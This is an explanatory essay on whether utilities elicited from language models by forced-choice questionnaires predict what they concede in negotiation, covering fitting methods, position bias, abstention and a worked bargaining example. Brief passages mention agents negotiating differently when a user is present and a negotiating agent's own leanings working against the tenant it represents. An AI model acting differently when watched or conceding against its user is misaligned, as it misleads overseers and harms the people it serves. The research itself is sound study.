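# Whether utility functions elicited from language models predict their concessions in dialogue

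## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots and AI agents are language models with further training in answering questions and carrying out tasks. In recent years, researchers have given these models long questionnaires made up of forced-choice questions, each of which offers two outcomes and requires the model to pick one. From the picks, the researchers work out a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the model tends to choose. A utility function can predict a model's other answers to the same kind of question rather well. It is still largely unknown whether it also predicts what the model gives up and what it insists on when it negotiates or argues with another agent.

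In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about outcomes as varied as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty. Two of these outcomes are jobs for the model itself: spending six hours helping an author edit a novel, and spending three hours making an infographic on the history of mathematics. Suppose a model picks the novel over the infographic in 97 of 100 trials, and the researchers then give it both jobs and connect it to a second agent, which has no job and asks for the novel. The model offers the infographic instead. After the second agent repeats its request twice, the model hands over the novel and keeps the infographic.

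The 97 picks can predict that last move only if several conditions hold. The picks must reflect the two jobs rather than the wording of the question or the order of the options. The model must rank the jobs the same way inside a conversation as outside one, even with the other agent's requests and its own replies in view. The ranking must also influence what the model writes, strongly enough to compete with trained politeness and whatever role the instructions set. The prediction also depends on what happens if the two agents never agree, which the questionnaire left out. If the model would then lose both jobs, handing over the novel follows from its ranking, provided that it would rather have one job than none and that the other agent will accept nothing else. If the model would keep both jobs, and values having both, the same move goes against the ranking.

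### Contexts, orderings and utilities

A model's context is the text it has when it writes: the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. In the usual experimental set-up, nothing else carries over from one query to the next. Questionnaires depend on a fresh context, which contains nothing from earlier questions. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, call for a "cold start" before every prompt, because a model tends to make its answers consistent with any earlier ones in its context. Even in a fresh context, the same question can draw different answers because models produce text partly by chance, so researchers repeat each question and count how often each answer occurs.

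Each offer and refusal in a negotiation stays in the context and can affect the next, so a model's concessions depend on one another, whereas a questionnaire yields hundreds of separate answers. This difference alone gives some reason to expect the model's concessions to differ from what its questionnaire answers would predict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. Here, preferences form an ordering when they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. In the standard illustration of why transitivity matters, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and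 C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until her money runs out. Critics dispute the argument's assumption that some sum is always small enough to be worth paying for the next swap, but the weakness it describes is a practical problem for anyone who has to bargain.

When an ordering over a list of outcomes is complete and transitive, a utility function u can represent it:

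u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y.

The numbers represent only the order of the outcomes. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same order as 300, 20 and 1, and "utility" in this sense is neither pleasure nor some good that the agent pursues. Bargaining often requires knowing how large the gaps between outcomes are, for example to judge whether a model should give up the novel in return for two smaller jobs. The classical way to measure these gaps is to offer choices between gambles. The utilities elicited from language models come from a different procedure. Mazeika and colleagues fit a statistical model in which the distance between two utilities, relative to the noise in the choices, determines how often one outcome is chosen over the other.

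### Saying, choosing and conceding

A model's stated preference is what it says it prefers when asked, and its revealed preference is what its choices in a task imply it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues correctly class the forced-choice answers they collected as stated preferences. The distinction is harder to draw for a language model than for a shopper, because a model's answer and its action may both be a few words of text.

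Researchers draw the line between stated and revealed preferences in different places. Gu and colleagues ask a model for a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then ask what a self-driving car should do in a particular emergency, and treat the second answer as the revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the emergency is as hypothetical as the principle. In their experiments, a choice counts as revealed only because the model must then start on the task it picked. Their stricter usage suits negotiation better. A concession matters because somebody has to live with the terms, so if nobody will carry them out, a model's concession may be closer to a stated preference than it looks.

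Inferring preferences from choices also requires knowing what the agent believes. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2024) rejects the theory that preferences simply are choices, and holds that they are rankings based on everything an agent finds relevant to a choice. A diner who wrongly believes that her favourite restaurant has closed will eat at another, and anyone who infers her preference from that choice will wrongly conclude that she prefers the second restaurant. The model that gave away the novel may likewise have believed, rightly or wrongly, that the other agent was about to leave.

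In a negotiation, two or more parties exchange proposals, and no party can settle the outcome alone. A concession is a move to terms or a position that the speaker ranks below its previous one, so identifying concessions requires knowing the speaker's ranking. A seller who comes down from $60 to $55 has conceded, because sellers want more money. A model that switches from the novel to the infographic has conceded only if it ranked the novel higher. If the questionnaire wrongly ranked the novel higher, the switch was not a concession.

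A party's no-deal value is the utility it gets if the negotiation ends without agreement, and it should refuse any offer worth less than that. In most experiments, the no-deal value and the rest of the stakes come from an assigned payoff, which is a scoring rule or price limit that the experimenter gives the model. For example, a model might be told to sell a lamp for as much as possible and never below $40, though it may have no preference of its own about lamps.

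### Coherence, prediction and stable values

Reports on the preferences of language models often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The claim of coherence is that a model's answers are consistent with one another, so that they contain few cycles and the utilities fitted to them have high held-out accuracy (accuracy in predicting choices excluded from the fitting). The claim of prediction is that the answers predict what the model does elsewhere, such as in a negotiation. The claim of stable values is that the model has dispositions to favour some outcomes over others, which persist through changes of wording, role and pressure and explain both its answers and its behaviour.

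Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems" have emerged in these models. Their main evidence is the coherence of the models' preferences, with some support from tests on free-form answers and on the models' internal activity. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, dispute this inference. They argue that a model's ranking of outcomes does not establish that the preferred outcome motivates anything the model later writes.

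A toy example shows that perfectly coherent utilities need not predict concessions. Suppose a model answers every forced-choice question by picking whichever outcome sounds more beneficial to society. Given four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, ordered from most to least beneficial-sounding, it will answer all six possible pairs without a cycle, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 will reproduce every answer. In dialogue, however, the same model refuses any request once and grants it when the other party repeats it. A counterpart that asks twice gets what it asked for, whether that is W or Z. The model gives up its top-ranked outcome as readily as its bottom-ranked one, so the utilities don't help predict its concessions.

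The gap is easy to overlook in people because the standard economic theory of choice assumes there is none. Besides completeness and transitivity, the theory assumes that preferences stay the same across contexts, last through the period under study, and determine what the agent chooses, given the agent's beliefs about what is possible. These assumptions are idealisations even for people. For a language model, each is an open empirical question, and a questionnaire given in fresh contexts is a weak test of all of them.

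A model's answers can predict its concessions even if the model has no stable values. This might happen whenever both come from the same role. The model might give one set of answers and matching concessions as a helpful assistant, and a different set of both as a hard-nosed broker. Each role would have its own coherent and predictive ranking, but no single ranking would hold across roles. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes model preferences in roughly this way, as a "context-indexed family of stances". Conversely, a model could give the same ranking in every role and never act on it.

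Philosophers face a closely related problem when they ask whether language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for a belief: it must be accurate, be coherent, and work uniformly across subject areas, and the model must use it in what it does. These requirements are separate, and each can be met to a different degree. The use requirement corresponds to the claim of prediction here, and the uniformity requirement to part of the claim of stability. For desires, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that on one family of views, an agent has a desire only if its behavioral dispositions as a whole are those of a being that acts to satisfy it. On such views, a questionnaire covers only a small part of the evidence, and the rest includes how the agent behaves under pressure from another agent.

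### Three kinds of dialogue

Experiments in which models give ground to one another fall into three kinds, and they do not all bear on the question equally.

In most of the research on negotiation, models bargain over a payoff they were given. In the buy-sell game of *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), one model plays a seller with a minimum acceptable price and the other a buyer with a maximum. In the negotiation games of *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), the experimenters set the buyer's value at between 0.8 and 1.5 times the product's base price, so a buyer at the low end loses money by paying the base price. The practice predates language models, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) traces it to competitions between automated negotiators with predefined utility functions. It lets the experimenter know exactly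 how much of the payoff each concession gives up. But if a model with a floor of $40 sells at $35, it has failed to follow its instructions. The sale isn't evidence of the model's own preferences, because the experimenter chose the $40. These games show how models concede, and they can uncover habits, such as giving in to repeated requests, that would also operate when a model's own preferences were at stake.

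In other experiments, models argue over a judgement. Two models might read the same moral dilemma, state their verdicts, exchange reasons and then say whether they have changed their verdicts. The model is not assigned a goal, so its verdict more closely reflects whatever values it has. But there is usually nothing to divide and no penalty for failing to agree, and giving way may be the correct response to a good argument. Utilities over outcomes do not determine how far a verdict should move when someone points out a fact the model had overlooked.

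The elicited utilities and the concessions concern the same things only when a model negotiates over outcomes that it has itself ranked, as with the novel and the infographic. A direct test would fit a model's own utilities and then let the model negotiate freely over the same outcomes. No published study seems to have done this in full, and the existing evidence covers only individual steps between utilities and concessions. Even the direct test would need careful interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that negotiation among people sometimes works by changing the parties' preferences until they conflict less. Similarly, a model that gives up its favourite outcome may have come to rank it lower by then.

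### Who needs the answer

People who audit models have taken up utility elicitation because it is easy to run and can bring out preferences that a model denies when asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compute the rates at which a model implicitly trades lives in one country against lives in another. These rates are alarming if they would guide an agent that bargains over the allocation of aid, but much less so if they describe only answers to questionnaires. Unobjectionable answers could also mislead auditors, since the model might still, under mild pressure, give away the things it ranked highest. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) write that preferences that do not drive behaviour would be "merely a curious phenomenon without practical implications". They add that if preferences do drive behaviour, users may get more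 or less help for reasons they know nothing about.

People who let a model negotiate for them have a different worry. A tenant who sends an agent to haggle over rent supplies the payoff and wants the agent's own preferences kept out of it. Wang and colleagues warn that those preferences may clash with the user's. If a model mildly favours outcomes that please the landlord, for example, it might concede on the terms where that preference conflicts with the tenant's interest. If elicited utilities predict concessions, a questionnaire could reveal this risk before the tenant signs anything. If they do not, the tenant would have to watch the agent negotiate to find out. Even that may be unreliable, because *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found, in experiments that gave agents simulated users with explicit utilities, that the user's presence can change how an agent negotiates.

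## How a utility function is fitted to forced choices, and how far it depends on the questions

In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published a procedure that several later studies reuse. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a horse to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt presents two of these as observations about the state of the world, labeled A and B, and asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with a single letter.

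Models sometimes favour a letter or a position whatever the options are, so the researchers ask about each pair in both orders. They ask each version ten times, giving twenty answers per pair, at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words). If a model picks the novel nine times out of ten as option A and seven out of ten as option B, it has chosen the novel in 16 of 20 answers, or 80%.

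Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair twenty times would take almost 2.5 million queries per model. The procedure instead starts with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits provisional utilities to the answers. It then repeatedly asks about new pairs whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, refitting the utilities after each round. Nearly any model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so asking about that pair would add little information, whereas a model could plausibly prefer either a kayak or a horse. For the same number of queries, this selection gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

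### From answers to numbers

The statistical model that turns the answers into utilities is a Thurstonian model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same procedure to questions about schooling, traces it to the law of comparative judgment that Thurstone published in 1927. A Thurstonian model gives each outcome a normally distributed utility instead of a fixed one. Each time a question comes up, it is as if the respondent drew one number for each outcome from that outcome's distribution and picked the outcome with the higher number. An outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx², which measures how much the draws scatter. The chance of choosing x over y is then

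P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

Suppose the novel has a mean of 1.0 and the infographic a mean of 0.4, with a variance of 0.5 each. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is also 1, so the formula gives Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If each variance were 2 instead, the denominator would be 2 and the formula would give Φ(0.3), or about 62%. With the same distance between the means, a model with larger variances chooses the novel less often.

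The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances whose predicted probabilities best match the recorded ones. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A mean of 1.0 is therefore informative only in comparison with the other means and variances from the same fit.

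The fitted numbers also predict the direction and strength of preferences in questions that the researchers left out of the fit. Suppose a third job has a mean of −0.2 and a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the infographic over it 73% of the time and the novel over it about 88% of the time (Φ(1.2)).

Held-out accuracy measures only how often the utilities correctly predict which of two outcomes the model picks more often. Mazeika and colleagues round both the predictions and the answers to whichever outcome came out ahead before comparing them. The prediction that the model picks the novel over the third job 88% of the time would count as correct whether the model actually picks the novel 55% of the time or every time. High held-out accuracy is thus evidence that the utilities put the outcomes in the right order, but much weaker evidence about the distances between them.

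### How coherent the answers were

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for more capable models. These models also chose more decisively and answered more consistently when the researchers varied the question.

To measure transitivity, the researchers drew random triples of outcomes and calculated how often the model's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways and two of these are cycles.

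These figures are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have long since replaced, but newer models also choose coherently. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the fitting in 2026 on seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

Random answers are unlikely to produce results like these, because utilities fitted to one set of pairs would then predict the rest no better than chance. But the toy model that always picks the more beneficial-sounding outcome would pass the same tests. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researchers hold out. In a list that runs from asteroid impacts to falling poverty, most randomly chosen pairs are easy, so a fit could score above 90% while doing poorly on close calls such as the novel against the infographic.

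The ranking also changed little when the questions were presented differently. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the phrasing, and replaced the labels A and B with numbers or colours. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. In the test closest to a conversation, they placed the questions inside long records of software engineering work and asked them again at ten points as more of the record came into view. The utilities of seven sampled outcomes barely changed. This is good evidence that the length of the context alone doesn't disturb the ranking. The records contained no demands about the outcomes, though, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold against a negotiating partner who makes them.

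The researchers also tested whether utilities guide choices when the model can answer freely. One question asks which one painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so 36.6% of the time.

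The free-form test comes closer than the paper's other results to supporting the claim of prediction, and is moderately encouraging. The score may understate the match, since naming a close second counts as a failure. But the model still answers a single hypothetical question, and nobody argues back or offers it something in exchange for choosing a different painting. The test therefore shows that the ranking holds in another answer format, which is only a small step toward predicting concessions in dialogue.

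Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, on the open models. The probes predicted each outcome's utility from the activity that its description produced. In larger models they predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers, so information about the ranking is present inside the model when it reads about an outcome. A probe trained on questionnaire answers cannot show whether the model uses that information when it composes an offer.

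### Order without distance

If a model chooses x over y in all twenty answers, the pair shows which outcome the model prefers but almost nothing about how strongly. Suppose again that each variance is 0.5, so the probability of choosing x is Φ of the gap between the means. With a gap of 3, the model would choose x 99.87% of the time, and the chance of twenty out of twenty would be about 97%. With a gap of 6 or 60, that chance would be practically 100%. Twenty unanimous answers fit all three gaps about equally well, so the size of the fitted gap must come from something other than these answers.

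Evidence about the size of the gap between x and y can come from other outcomes. If several outcomes lie between them, and the model's choices between each one and the next vary, the small gaps between neighbours can be added up to a large one. Choosing pairs adaptively helps because it selects close comparisons. But the method works only if the model's choices vary, and those of more capable models vary less. Although Mazeika and colleagues read this decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences, it also removes evidence about the size of the gaps. The problem is worse at temperature zero, which Zhou and Ackerman used, because the same question then nearly always gets the same answer and repeating it adds almost nothing.

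Gambles partly test whether the gaps between utilities carry information beyond the order of the outcomes. If receiving $100 has a utility of 2 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues included such gambles among the outcomes and found that a gamble's utility came closer to the average utility of its possible results as models became more capable. The same held for events whose probabilities the model had to work out for itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average over individual candidates, weighted by their chances. A utility function that captured only the order of the outcomes would not be expected to pass this test, so the gaps probably carry some information, at least in the larger models.

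A more direct approach uses a model's internal scores instead of counting its answers. Before a model writes a letter, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word or symbol it could write next. The difference between the scores for "A" and "B" can be large or small even when the model would always write "A". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read these scores directly in seven open models and estimated the difference from repeated answers or reported probabilities in five proprietary ones. Each question offered two investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%.

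The order of preference was largely consistent. Every model favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk over those that were worse on both counts. In eleven of the twelve models, at least 95% of the preference chains that Buchanan and Foster tested were transitive, compared with 86% in Claude 4.5 Haiku. Strength of preference was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others, so it should not have affected the choice between them. They scored its effect on a scale where 1 means that the odds between the original two stayed the same. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. On a single question, a score of 0.92 would correspond to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 to a factor of about 15.

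These results come from one narrow kind of question, which the models answered without reasoning first. They still suggest that the gaps are unstable, not just hard to observe. When one option is well ahead, the odds can change fifteenfold without altering the choice, so a questionnaire that records only choices will not detect the change. The next section covers how the size of the gaps enters into bargaining.

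The distinction between order and distance also affects how to read the most widely quoted results of the method, the exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and then looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States came out equal to one in Japan.

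A high exchange rate between lives in two countries can mean a strong preference between the countries or a weak response to the number of lives. Suppose the curves for the two countries have the same slope a and differ in b by 0.69. With a combined variance of 1, the model would choose the favoured country in about 75% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives. This mild preference gives an exchange rate of two to one if the slope is 1, but ten to one if the slope is 0.3, because the model then responds only weakly to numbers. A strong preference and a weak response to numbers could lead to quite different behaviour in a negotiation over aid.

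### Habits of position

Averaging over both orders of the options is supposed to cancel any habit of picking a particular letter. A model that always answers "A" chooses x in one order and y in the other, so x averages 50% and the fit treats the model as indifferent between x and y.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders usually has no clear preference between the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. So the model was responding to the content of the options, and seems to have answered "A" by default when it had no clear preference. As further evidence, they show that across many models the utilities predict held-out choices considerably better when the fit averages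 over both orders. People in experiments sometimes do the same thing when they have to choose between options they like equally.

But a habit strong enough to decide ties will also decide near-ties. In the example of the novel and the infographic, the gap is 0.6 and the true preference for the novel is 73%. If being listed first adds 2 units of utility, the model chooses the novel with probability Φ(2.6), or 99.5%, when it comes first and Φ(−1.4), or about 8%, when it comes second. The average is 54%, so the fitted gap would be about 0.1 instead of 0.6. With a gap of 4, the average would still be about 99%. In this example, averaging never reverses the order of two outcomes, but it shrinks small gaps almost to zero while large ones remain clear.

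The improvement in held-out accuracy is consistent with both interpretations. A Thurstonian model has no term for position, so averaging out the habit of answering "A" would improve the fit whether "A" expressed indifference or overrode a weak preference. The car example is also ambiguous. It shows that GPT-4o values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000, but within that range the habit may hide a real preference.

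Such habits are common and often strong. When Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical portfolios, nine put nearly all their probability on one of the two labels. The habit affected choices in their tests only where the options were the same or nearly so, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' view that it appears when a model has no clear preference. How much it matters then depends on how many of the options are close. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by models. The order of presentation decided the choice on 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Several of those models are old, and texts on the same subject are harder to tell apart than two unrelated outcomes. Still, a questionnaire about outcomes that two agents might negotiate over will contain many close pairs.

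Instead of averaging, researchers can include the effect of order as a separate term in the fitted model. *DIAL* (2026) does this to correct models that judge the quality of texts. It uses a close relative of the Thurstonian model, but the same approach works with the Thurstonian model itself. In the example above, the frequencies of 99.5% and 8% correspond to distances of 2.6 and −1.4. Half their sum, (2.6 − 1.4) / 2, is the true gap of 0.6. For a single pair, this calculation requires both frequencies to be strictly between 0% and 100%, and ten answers per order will often be too few for that. A fit that assumes the same order effect across all pairs can pool the evidence, however, and researchers could reanalyse existing answers in this way.

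### Letting the model decline to choose

Forced choice is meant to bring out weak preferences. A model trained to avoid taking sides might answer "it depends" to almost any question, and requiring it to choose is a way around this. But a firm priority and an arbitrary pick can then appear as the same letter in the data.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' value rankings depend on the question format. They gave 24 models questions about 16 abstract values, such as privacy, truthfulness and justice. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict. Every pair appeared in both orders and in five wordings, which made 1,200 questions per model. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two actions, each labelled with the values it served. Choosing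 an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for the other action's values, and a chess-style rating system turned these results into a ranking. The dilemmas are hypothetical, so both rankings would count as stated preferences under Wang and colleagues' stricter usage.

The researchers then also let the models answer that the values matter equally or that it depends. In the questions about stated preferences, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Under forced choice, all of these answers would have entered the data as preferences.

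Mahajan and colleagues measured how this affected the match between the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When models had to choose both in the questions about their stated preferences and in the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could answer neutrally about their stated preferences but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose in most models, reaching about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers left the neutral answers out of the ranking, so the stated ranking rested only on comparisons in which the model chose an option when it could have answered neutrally.

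Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, so the good match in the mixed design depended on making the models choose in the dilemmas. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and a ranking built from the few remaining choices is bound to be unreliable, so the low correlations don't show that these models' values have no bearing on their choices.

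The defenders of forced choice are right that it can reveal something, because the models' choices in the dilemmas followed their volunteered priorities, even though many would have declined to choose if allowed. But the leanings about abstract values that forced choice extracted made predictions worse. Anyone predicting behaviour from a questionnaire would do better to let the model abstain, and to make predictions only about the pairs where it chose.

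Models may be unusually likely to abstain when asked about abstract values, because whether privacy should outweigh truthfulness really does depend on the circumstances. They have less reason to abstain when choosing between receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. This is a reason not to assume that half of the preferences in Mazeika and colleagues' data would disappear if their models could abstain. But a negotiation rarely forces a choice between two options. A model can ask a question, suggest a compromise or say that it has no strong view, so it may not insist at all on an option whose fitted utility is only slightly higher.

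Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring the rankings closer together by putting each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its instructions for the dilemmas and telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This rarely improved the correlation and often reduced it, and in the Claude models it consistently reduced it. The task may be partly responsible, since the model has to work out which values each action serves and may disagree with the labels. But if a model doesn't reliably follow its own ranking even when its instructions include it, researchers need independent evidence before treating a ranking inferred from its answers as a guide to its behaviour.

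### Putting a price on the gaps

Utilities have no natural unit, but the differences between them can be expressed in money. If a model will accept a worse room for $50 less but not for $40 less, then the better room is worth between $40 and $50 more to it than the worse one, whatever scale the utilities are on.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, derived prices for hotel-room features from forced choices. They asked models to choose on behalf of a user between the rooms in each of 240 pairs, which differed in view, floor, price and other features. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of a room being chosen. If a harbour view raises utility by 0.6, for example, and every extra 100 Hong Kong dollars lowers it by 0.2, the view is worth 300 Hong Kong dollars. Doubling both numbers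 leaves this price unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit in which utility is measured.

Fitting a utility function to choices between rooms produced prices that made economic sense for three larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the prices were generally higher than those from an earlier study of human guests. The method failed for four smaller models, which tended to pick the first room whatever its features. Some of their estimates implied that they preferred to pay more. Even the larger models' prices rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when it described a student on a tight budget. An assistant ought to adapt to its user in this way. But because the prices depend on the prompt as well as the model, they don't measure a fixed utility function.

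Asking for the prices outright would be simpler, provided the answers agree with one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low. One kind of question asked for the most this user would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. Another showed two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to find the offers equally good.

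A single utility function can produce the two kinds of answer only if they are consistent. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y, and that X costs $360 and Y costs $220. The user would then gain $40 of value from X and $80 from Y. When asked to compare the offers directly, the model should answer that the price of Y could rise by $40 before the user was indifferent. If it answers $90, no assignment of values to the two flights can reproduce all three answers.

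Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, fifteen times each, and divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and user description. For each group, they found the item values that best reproduced the model's average answers, then tested whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would explain. The errors were larger in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers let each item take any value, so a wrong assumption about what makes a flight or a room attractive can't explain these errors.

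A statistical test with this many answers can detect trivial errors, so the size of the errors matters more than the test result. For flights and apartments, the errors were modest, between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price, averaged over the user descriptions. For hotels, they were between 18.9% and 44.9%. However, the hotel questions covered only three kinds of room and had a different design, so the larger errors may have little to do with hotels themselves.

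Most of the disagreement arose between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the direct comparison differed detectably from the gap between the separate valuations in 42% to 88% of cases, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. As with the portfolios of Buchanan and Foster, both methods mostly favoured the same option but differed on how much better it was.

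Errors also built up when the researchers divided one comparison into many small steps. In a supplementary test, they gradually changed a single feature, such as the length of a flight, and added up the answers along the way. For the open model GPT-OSS 120B, the total differed from the direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen. The test used only four sequences, and in some models the errors levelled off after eight steps, but it still gives reason for caution when measuring large gaps by adding up small ones. The same problem may arise in negotiations, where parties often move towards each other in small steps.

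The audit bears only indirectly on the models' own preferences. The models estimated what a described user would pay, and they gave dollar amounts instead of choosing between options, so the results do not contradict the high held-out accuracy of forced-choice utilities. The results are evidence against assuming that a model has one set of values that every question format will recover. Ford and colleagues tested no human subjects, so it is unknown whether people would do better, and what people say they would pay is also known to depend on how the question is worded.

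## What an elicited utility function predicts about concessions

Even a perfectly accurate utility function predicts only part of what a negotiator will do. Suppose a model holds three jobs, A, B and C, and another agent, which has no job, asks for some of them. The model values A at 1.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.2, while the other agent values them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If they fail to agree, the model loses all three jobs and gets a substitute worth 0.8, and the other agent gets nothing. Their no-deal values are therefore 0.8 and 0.

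Assuming for now that these numbers are exact, they help predict which job the model gives up first, which offers it refuses, where the two agents settle and how fast they get there. Roughly speaking, each of these predictions needs more additional assumptions than the one before it.

### Which job goes first

The model should give up C before B, and B before A, because it loses least by giving up C. This prediction uses only the order of the jobs, but it assumes that the model's ranking of any two jobs doesn't depend on whether it has the third. If C were reading a novelist's earlier books and A were editing her new one, giving up C might make A much less attractive, and the model could reasonably give up B first.

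Predicting whether the model would sooner give up A or both B and C requires the stronger assumption that utilities are additive, meaning that a package is worth the sum of its parts. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical way to represent preferences in negotiations over several issues. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings) uses a version in which each issue has a weight and the weights add up to 1. In the example, the weights would be 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

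If the model can give up either A or both B and C, it should give up the two jobs, because A is worth 1.2 and B and C are worth only 0.7 together. If the jobs were worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their order would be the same, but the model should give up A instead. The prediction therefore depends on the differences between the utilities, which forced choices measure less reliably than the order.

A concession also has to make the other side more willing to agree. Negotiators do well to trade issues that matter little to them for issues that matter more, a practice known as logrolling. If the model gives up C, it loses 0.2 in utility and the other agent gains 0.9, so the model loses about 0.22 for each unit the other agent gains. That ratio is 0.83 for B and 4 for A, so C, the job with the least utility to the model, is also the best one to offer. If the other agent gained 0.9 from B and only 0.1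 from C, the ratio would be 0.56 for B and 2 for C. A model that could infer this should offer B first, although B has more utility to it than C. An observer who sees the model offer B first therefore can't conclude anything without knowing the other agent's utilities and whether the model could infer them.

Conversely, researchers in automated negotiation often infer preferences from offers. One common formula raises the estimated weight of an issue whenever an opponent leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next, and raises it by less as the deadline approaches. Kuru and colleagues showed language models an opponent's offers and asked them for the hidden weights. The models recovered the weights well, in some cases better than the formulas did.

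Applying such a method to a model's own offers would produce weights to compare with its questionnaire utilities, but the method assumes that offers follow preferences. A model that grants any request made twice will keep A if nobody asks for it, and the formula will then give A a high weight. The comparison means little unless the other agent asks for different jobs in different negotiations.

### Which offers to refuse

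Giving up A alone leaves the model with 0.7, less than the 0.8 it gets without a deal, so it should refuse. Giving up B and C leaves it with 1.2, which is acceptable. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) calls a deal individually rational when it leaves no party worse off than having no deal.

| The model gives up | Value left to the model | Value to the other agent | Better than no deal for the model? |
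|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 1.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 1.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B and C | 1.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| A and C | 0.5 | 1.2 | No |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| All three | 0 | 1.8 | No |
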